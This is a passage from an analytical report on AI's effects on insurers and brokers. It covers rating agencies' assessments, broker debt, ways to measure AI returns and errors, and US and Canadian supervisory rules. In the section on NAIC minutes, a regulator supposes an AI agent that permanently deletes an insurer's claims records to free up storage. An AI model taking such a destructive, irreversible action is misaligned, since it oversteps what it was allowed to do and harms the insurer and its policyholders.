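The July report also concluded that AI creates new vulnerabilities faster than it reduces existing ones. This could still fit Holmes's more optimistic "neutral to positive" view, because a rating depends on the size of the risks and the capital available to absorb them, and new risks can appear quickly while remaining small. The conclusion may also describe banks better than insurers. Musselwhite lists "deposit volatility" among the growing dangers, and insurers don't take deposits as banks do.

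Moody's expects AI to widen the gap between strong and weak insurers, with large insurers gaining most. A $5 million AI platform adds 0.1 percentage points to the expense ratio of an insurer with $5 billion of premiums and two points to that of an insurer with $250 million. Small insurers may have fewer old systems to replace and can change direction more easily. Mixides reported that Moody's thinks mid-sized insurers could struggle most, because they have more complex operations than small insurers and smaller budgets than large ones. Life insurers should see smaller effects, but may keep more of their gains because their customers tend to stay longer.

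### Why retail distribution is the most exposed

Distribution is the industry's word for selling insurance. Moody's considered retail property and casualty distribution the most exposed to near-term disruption of all the financial businesses it examined. It based this on the business's high transaction volumes, routine processes and standardised products, according to *Moody's*, Recamara's (2026) article on the July report. Recamara takes the finding to apply mainly to brokers that sell standard policies to households and small businesses.

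Car insurance shows why. An agent who sells a $1,500 policy at a 10% commission earns $150 for asking standard questions, comparing a few prices and completing the sale. A chatbot connected to enough insurers could do most of that. The furniture maker's insurance is harder to automate because someone has to find out how the workshop stores its varnish and persuade an underwriter that the new sprinklers justify a lower price.

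Moody's also expects AI to narrow the gap between what brokers and their customers know, as customers become better able to compare products and assess their own risks. The agency thinks this will move income between companies more than it reduces demand, and that easier comparison could even lead people to buy more cover.

Insurance brokers' shares fell by about 9% on 9 February 2026 after two companies launched assistants based on ChatGPT technology, according to Fortune's *$15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI* (2026). The companies were Insurify, an American site that compares car insurance prices, and Tuio, a Spanish home insurer. WTW fell 12.1%, Aon 9.9% and Brown & Brown 6.9% that day, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.5%, according to Divine's *Stock Shock*.

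The pattern doesn't fit Moody's analysis well, because WTW and Aon mainly advise large companies, and an app for comparing car insurance can't replace that advice. Investors may have feared what would come next, or sold shares across the whole group.

In March, Bank of America's research arm estimated that more than $15 billion of insurance commissions were "low complexity" and at some risk of going to AI services instead of brokers, Fortune reported. That figure is an estimate of the income exposed, not a forecast of brokers' losses.

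The change may not be quick. Globalisation, digitisation and the rise of online platforms all left the basic economics of insurance intact, according to McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance*. Even in a badly disrupted sector, many companies may be fine. In an earlier ranking of industries by exposure to AI, Moody's marked a sector as disrupted if at least 10% of its companies would face significant pressure, according to Finextra's *Moody's warns slow AI adoption could erode margins and market share*. Large companies in such a sector could still gain.

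### What the 12 to 18 months refer to

According to the introduction to Recamara's article on the July report, Moody's gives most firms "12 to 18 months to adapt under its base case", meaning the outcome it considers most likely. Counted from the report's publication, that period would end between July 2027 and January 2028.

The time frame in Moody's July report is probably a forecasting period, not a deadline after which companies that failed to adapt would be in trouble. Moody's industry outlooks usually look 12 to 18 months ahead, as its June outlook for insurance brokers did. If the July report used the same period, Moody's was saying that it expected no sudden upheaval in that time. "Most firms" seems to cover financial companies in general, not just brokers.

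Companies would have less time if AI developed faster than in the base case. Moody's has separately described three possible futures, in which AI remains an assistant, becomes a productivity engine or upends whole economies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says*.

Even as a rough guide, 12 to 18 months is shorter than the 28 months that businesses in Gallagher's survey expected to wait for a return on AI. A broker that started in July 2026 would therefore have to decide whether to expand its systems before it knew whether they would earn a return.

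### Brokers' growth and debt

Brokers were already growing more slowly for reasons other than AI. Organic growth, which excludes revenue from acquisitions, was in the high single digits between 2021 and 2024 for brokers with investment-grade ratings, the safer half of the scale. By Moody's June 2026 report, it had slowed to about 3% to 4%, Mixides reported. Moody's blamed falling insurance prices and a weaker economy. It also expected wholesale and specialty brokers, which place unusual risks, to slow from double-digit to mid-single-digit growth.

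The report did not treat AI as a significant threat to the core business of large brokers, because they advise medium-sized and large companies with complex needs. That view is compatible with the July report if the brokers in danger are those selling simple policies. Many of those brokers are probably too small to have a credit rating, although large brokers have bought many small agencies.

But the slowdown could hide early losses to AI. If a broker's growth drops from 8% to 3% and chatbots account for one percentage point of that drop, analysts will not be able to tell from its total revenue. Customer retention would be more informative, especially if the broker reported it separately for households, small businesses and large companies.

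Even small losses matter for rated brokers because they carry so much debt, about $162 billion in May 2026. Moody's compares a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). It expected debt to be around 3 times EBITDA for investment-grade brokers and 6.5 to 7.5 times for those with lower, speculative-grade ratings.

Suppose two brokers each have revenue of $100 million and EBITDA of $30 million. Each then loses $5 million of commissions to AI services and can't cut its costs.

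| | Cautious broker | Indebted broker |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $90m | $210m |
| Debt divided by EBITDA, before the loss | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Debt divided by EBITDA, after the loss | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| EBITDA left after 8% interest, before the loss | $22.8m | $13.2m |
| EBITDA left after 8% interest, after the loss | $17.8m | $8.2m |

The cautious broker has 22% less left after interest, and the indebted one 38% less. But Moody's expected brokers' profit margins to stay broadly stable and considered their debt manageable, partly because most clients renew and brokers can adjust their costs.

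### Fitch and Morningstar DBRS

Fitch examined how AI could lead to downgrades in an October 2026 study. It tested 107 types of business over five years against three adverse scenarios and gave each a 10–20% chance of happening, according to Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026). In one scenario, AI weakens established companies faster than they can adapt. In another, AI earns less than investors hoped and spending on it falls. In the third, lenders and investors lose money on companies exposed to AI.

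Insurance brokers scored 60, which indicates pronounced pressure and a possible downgrade of one or more notches. About 86% of the types of business scored 40 or less. *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks* (Randall, 2026) reports that retail banks and private wealth firms scored 40, which still signals a possible one-notch downgrade in an adverse scenario. Beinsure's headline calls insurance "insulated", but that doesn't rule out a one-notch downgrade for some insurers.

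A score of 60 is not a prediction of a downgrade. Even if every broker were downgraded one notch whenever AI outpaced established companies, Fitch's odds imply only a 10–20% chance of such a downgrade over five years. In an earlier report, Fitch said AI was not a near-term driver of financial companies' ratings and that large savings had yet to appear, according to TechNode Global.

Fitch and Moody's agree that AI threatens the business of selling insurance more than the business of providing it, but they may disagree about advice. Investment Executive reported that Fitch, in a report on American finance, argued that AI could fully replace services such as financial advice if customers came to trust it. Moody's expects large brokers' advisory work to be hard to automate. But Fitch was writing about people's savings, and a company may be slower to trust a chatbot with the insurance on its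 factories, particularly if it can sue a broker for bad advice but not the chatbot's maker.

Morningstar DBRS puts more weight on how well insurers control their AI. In July 2025, it said in *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI* that AI could affect a rating through an insurer's franchise (its market position and reputation) and its risk profile. Nadja Dreff, who leads its insurance ratings, said in a press release on the report that AI could "both enhance and damage franchise strength" by changing customers' experience. By December 2026, the agency was treating AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers and reinsurers, according to *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026). That headline suggests the agency also sees a danger in adopting AI too slowly.

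### What an analyst can judge without ROI figures

An analyst can judge an insurer's current finances without knowing its return on AI, because the accounts include last year's costs whatever caused them. American insurers also file annual statements with state regulators. These statements list salaries and software costs separately and show how estimates of past years' claims have changed. The analyst needs management's help mainly to explain these figures and forecast future ones.

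| Possible effect of AI | Visible in accounts and filings | Known mainly from management |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Expense ratio, salaries, total software costs | AI's share of the spending and of any saving |
| Better pricing | Loss ratio, revised estimates of old claims | Whether the newest policies have the right prices |
| Stronger competition | Premium growth, combined ratio compared with rivals' | Which customers left, and why |
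| Dependence on suppliers | Very little | Contract terms, plans for an outage |
| Lawsuits | Large cases and money set aside for them | Errors that customers haven't noticed |
| Cyberattacks | Losses from past attacks | Weaknesses in current systems |

Suppose an insurer with a loss ratio of 68% plans to use AI to lower its expense ratio from 29% to 26%. An analyst who expects the plan to work will forecast a combined ratio of 94%, rather than the 97% forecast by an analyst who ignores it. On $100 million of annual premiums, the forecasts differ by $3 million a year, or $9 million over three years. That is 15% of the insurer's $60 million of capital, which could matter if its rating were already in doubt.

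Comparing results from offices that received the AI system at different times would help the analyst choose between the two forecasts. Without that comparison, a cautious analyst will count the cost of AI now but count the savings only once they appear in the accounts. An insurer with a good system but no records of its results could therefore wait years for the savings to count toward its rating.

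Missing ROI figures could make an indebted broker's rating too generous. Companies often add expected savings to the EBITDA they show lenders. If the indebted broker's $30 million EBITDA included $3 million of AI savings that never arrived, its debt would be 7.8 times its EBITDA, not 7.0. An analyst should leave such savings out unless the broker can show where they will come from.

ROI figures would reveal little about the most serious danger to an insurer, a pricing model that sets premiums too low. Claims can take years to arrive, and in the meantime the insurer could report an excellent return from the hours its underwriters saved. Records of how the insurer tested the model, and who can switch it off, would be more useful. That may be one reason Morningstar DBRS concentrates on governance.

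However, much of the evidence on governance also comes from management, and some of the sudden growth in AI governance that Celent found may be mostly on paper. KBRA's analysts meet executives as part of the rating process, and analysts can use such meetings to ask for test results and incident logs. But companies usually pay for their own ratings, which gives an agency some reason not to press them too hard.

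## Do insurers track AI's errors and harms better than its returns?

On paper, insurers probably do track AI's errors and harms better than its returns. More of them have AI policies and governance committees than have good measures of AI's returns, and supervisors increasingly ask how insurers test their models. But an insurer can have a committee without counting AI's errors, and few insurers seem sure they could prove that their controls work.

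Errors should be easier to measure than returns. A senior adjuster can compare a denied claim with the policy and judge whether the denial was right. To calculate a return, the insurer also has to work out what would have happened without the AI.

### What can go wrong for a policyholder, and who would notice

An AI summary of a claim might cite an exclusion that a later amendment removed. If the adjuster doesn't check, the insurer denies a valid claim. Appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but many customers accept a denial, so the insurer also needs to review a random sample of denials.

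Suppose an insurer denies 5,000 claims a year and 100 customers (2%) win an appeal. Senior adjusters review 400 randomly chosen denials and find that 32 (8%) were wrong. That implies about 400 wrong denials a year, give or take 130, so appeals revealed about a quarter of them. If each file takes an hour to review at $60 an hour, the review costs $24,000. To learn whether AI caused the mistakes, the insurer would also have to review denials by adjusters who worked without it.

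In health insurance, a wrong denial can delay treatment. In September 2026, four members of Congress introduced the Doctors Not AI Act, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The bill would allow only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and would require that professional to review the patient's circumstances independently.

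Unfair prices are harder for customers to notice, because each customer sees only their own. Insurers can generally charge people different prices legally if the differences reflect expected costs and aren't based on a forbidden characteristic such as race. To find unfair differences, an insurer can compare premiums with claims for each group of customers. If drivers in one district pay $1,000 a year and those in another pay $1,200, but claims average $680 in both, the loss ratios are 68% and 57%. The second group appears to be paying $200 too much. With only a few hundred drivers in each district, though, one serious injury could create or hide such a gap. Insurers often don't record customers' race, so a test for racial discrimination may have to rely on estimates from names and addresses.

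A chatbot can also invent an answer about coverage. It might tell the furniture maker from the earlier example that the policy covers sprinkler leaks when it excludes them, and the owner might find out only after a pipe bursts. The insurer can look for these errors by asking the chatbot questions with known answers and by checking a sample of real conversations against the policies. Even if reviewers find no mistakes in 300 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, or about 200 wrong answers for a chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a month.

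Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, has argued that a chatbot's false answer can be corrected because an employee can supply the right information. Stolyarov contrasted this with an AI agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage space, according to minutes published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026). The argument holds only if the insurer spots the false answer before the customer relies on it.

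Many policyholders are wary of AI in claims. Insurance Business' *Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (2026) reports that they accept it for general questions, but that trust drops to 45% for filing a claim. The figure comes from a study by Hi Marley, which sells messaging software to insurers. The trade magazine CLM reports on a survey of 1,000 customers by the outsourcing company Genpact and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Only 10% were comfortable relying on a chatbot alone when no employee was available, but 46% were open to AI if it brought a real benefit such as faster claims.

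These figures matter for returns because if customers ask the chatbot a question and then phone an employee to check the answer, the insurer pays for both. The figures don't show how often AI makes mistakes, which customers have little way of knowing.

### What supervisors want insurers to record

State regulators supervise American insurers, and the NAIC drafts common rules that each state can choose to adopt. In December 2023 the NAIC (2023) approved a model bulletin on AI, which reminds insurers that existing laws on claims, prices and unfair practices apply whatever tools they use. The NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted it by 1 May 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, and Florida is listed in neither group.

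| Rule | Status | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | In use in 24 states and the District of Columbia in May 2026 | Written AI programme, inventory of predictive models, results of testing, checks on suppliers |
| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Draft of August 2026, with adoption planned for November | Number of AI systems by department, model inventory, tests of high-risk models, sources of data, handling of complaints |
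| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | In force since 2023, amended in October 2025 | Inventory of models that use outside consumer data, tests for unfair discrimination and their results |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Inventory of all models with risk ratings, model usage, reviews and monitoring |

Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme covering the AI it uses to support regulated decisions, with senior managers responsible for the programme. The insurer should test its models before and after launch, including for "model drift", a decline in performance as new data become less like the training data. Where appropriate, its supplier contracts should let it audit those suppliers. The bulletin describes what an examiner may ask to see but doesn't require specific documents.

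The bulletin also carries no authority of its own and deliberately leaves "bias" and "harm" undefined, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. It focuses on "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that hurt a customer and break insurance rules. Two insurers that make the same mistakes could therefore report different numbers of adverse outcomes if their lawyers interpret those rules differently. In 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign yet of significant enforcement.

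The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement would make examinations more specific by giving regulators a set of questionnaires they can add to their normal examinations of an insurer's finances or treatment of customers. Twelve states, including Florida, took part in a pilot from March to September 2026. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it began. The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists for 14–17 November in Dallas.

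An insurer would first state how many AI systems each department uses. It would then count the models that directly affect customers and, separately, the models that have a material effect on its finances. It would divide each of these two counts into generalised linear models (an older statistical method common in pricing), generative or agentic AI, and other machine learning. The answers would resolve much of the ambiguity in Moody's survey, but regulators will keep them confidential.

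For high-risk models, regulators can also ask when the model was last tested, how the insurer checks it for accuracy and unfair discrimination, and whether any authority has acted against the insurer over it. For models that directly affect customers, they can ask how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the August draft, lists new questions on how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee outside suppliers.

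An examiner doesn't have to ask every question, and can stop after the first questionnaire if an insurer uses little AI. An insurer can also refer to answers it has already given another state, which should reduce the work for the trade groups' members.

Colorado's regulation is stricter about discrimination. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) describes the state's original rules for life insurers as more prescriptive than the bulletin. The rules have also applied to private car and health insurers since October 2025. They cover models that use consumer data from outside the insurer, such as credit records. Insurers must document how they test those models for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it.

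California's insurance department is still gathering information from insurers on how they use and govern AI, what role suppliers play and how AI affects their operations. Answers are due on 30 December, two weeks after a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that the state will also require insurers to assess how AI and other risks could affect their finances.

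In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the finances of federally regulated insurers and banks. Its *Guideline E-23* will cover life insurers as well as property and casualty insurers. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says the guideline applies to every type of model and prohibits none, and companies had 18 months to prepare. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) explains that an insurer will have to examine its riskier models more closely, judging each model's risk by its weaknesses and by how much its results matter. Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* adds that insurers will have to track how they use each model, including those from outside suppliers, and retire models they no longer use.

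### What insurers do in practice

In Grant Thornton's survey of 100 insurance executives, described earlier, 61% said their board had AI governance policies, but only 24% were very confident they could pass an independent review of their AI governance within 90 days, Claims Journal reported. So at least 37 of the 61 executives whose boards had policies were less than very confident of passing, though some may have been fairly confident. Grant Thornton found that even insurers with controls often have the evidence scattered across teams and software. For example, an insurer might have tested a fraud model properly but be unable to find the results in time.

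The 24% is 11 points higher than the 13% of AM Best's respondents who were very confident of measuring ROI accurately. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the surveys asked different people, and Grant Thornton's question was harder because it set a 90-day deadline, so the comparison is only weak evidence that insurers are better at governance than at measuring returns.

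Genpact and AWS offer a better comparison because they asked the same 200 insurance executives about both. CLM reports that 69% had an AI governance committee or council, while just over 35% had the right performance indicators to measure AI. But setting up a committee is much easier than choosing good indicators, and some committees may never see an error rate. Both sponsors also sell services that insurers use for AI.

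AM Best's evidence on suppliers is less encouraging. Insurance Journal reported that only 18% of its respondents considered the risk from third-party models a challenge, although 68% got some of their AI from third parties. At least half of all respondents therefore used outside AI without considering its risks a challenge. They may have had good contracts or more pressing concerns. But a supplier can update a model even if the insurer changes nothing, and the insurer's earlier test results then apply only to the old version.

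Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that when the agency asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, according to the NAIC's minutes. AM Best learns most of this in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much written documentation. The agency has no formal process for collecting such documents, so some insurers may have documents it hasn't seen. Imsirovic was most concerned about companies new to AI that adopt it without thinking it through.

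Imsirovic suggested asking for an example of an employee challenging an AI system's output and changing the result. Such an example is better evidence than a policy, but it could be a rare exception. A record of every override would be more informative but still ambiguous. If adjusters accept 99.8% of an AI system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. The insurer could find out which by adding known mistakes to a set of closed files and counting how many the adjusters catch.

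### Could the same records measure returns?

Records of errors and harms could provide part of an ROI calculation, and the insurer has to pay for many of them anyway.

| Record | Use in measuring returns | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Shows which systems need a budget and an owner | Costs and benefits |
| Usage figures | Reveal licences that nobody uses | Whether the work improved |
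| Test results | Show how often the AI is right | How often staff were right without it |
| Overrides | Show how much correction the AI needs | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Help to estimate the cost of mistakes | Customers who never complained |
| Financial impact, as in the NAIC supplement | Identifies systems with large effects | Smaller effects, and a comparison with the cost of the AI |

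The invented claims tool summarises 100,000 claims a year. If the override log records corrections to 8% of the summaries and each correction takes ten minutes, adjusters spend about 1,330 hours a year on corrections, at a cost of $80,000. The insurer could use that figure to check its $250,000 estimate for human review. It could not tell from the log how long the adjusters would have needed without the tool.

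The supplement's question about financial impact is the closest to a question about returns, but regulators use it to find out whether a model could change their view of the insurer's finances. They therefore set a dollar threshold or accept the insurer's own. If the threshold were $5 million, the claims tool could cost $1.2 million and raise claim payments by $3 million, making it a poor investment, and the insurer would still not have to count its effect as material.

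Most of these records also cover only work that involves AI. Without similar records for work done without it, the insurer can't tell what difference AI made. Adding them may be fairly cheap. The NAIC's bulletin mentions comparison with expert review as one way to validate a model, and an insurer could use the same review to look for overpayments. The overpayment test described earlier needs 1,600 files from each group. If senior adjusters already check that many AI-assisted files, the insurer has to pay only for reviewing the 1,600 files handled without AI, which would cost $96,000. Both samples would have to be random and include paid as well as denied claims.

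To calculate an AI tool's return, an insurer would still need the tool's cost and the value of the time saved, which the compliance department is unlikely to have. Adding columns for annual cost, baseline and responsible manager to the model inventory would bring together most of the information needed.

### Does tested governance improve ROI?

Grant Thornton argues that tested governance gives insurers the confidence to use AI in more valuable work, "leading to improved ROI and revenue growth". This is plausible, since an insurer that has tested a pricing model on past policies can use it more widely with less fear of a costly mistake, and one that keeps good records may spend less time answering regulators. But Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance, and its survey doesn't show that better governance caused higher returns.

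In the survey, 44% of insurance executives said governance or compliance challenges had contributed to an AI project failing or underperforming. Weak controls may have let bad systems through, or slow approvals may have delayed good ones. More governance would help with the first problem but could worsen the second. Even if well-governed insurers did report higher returns, that could be because competent managers are good at both governance and getting returns from AI.

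Governance also costs money. Compliance and testing account for $150,000 of the claims tool's annual cost, and without them its ROI on the cash basis would be −5% instead of −17%. To break even, the testing has to prevent losses of $1.50 per claim, which is far too little for the insurer to detect in its payments. But as with the overpayment test, even a small chance of catching a large error would justify the cost.

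By contrast, full testing would probably lower the return on a writing assistant that drafts internal emails. The NAIC's bulletin and OSFI's guideline both allow lighter controls where the risk is lower, so an insurer that tests every AI tool equally may be spending more than its supervisors require.
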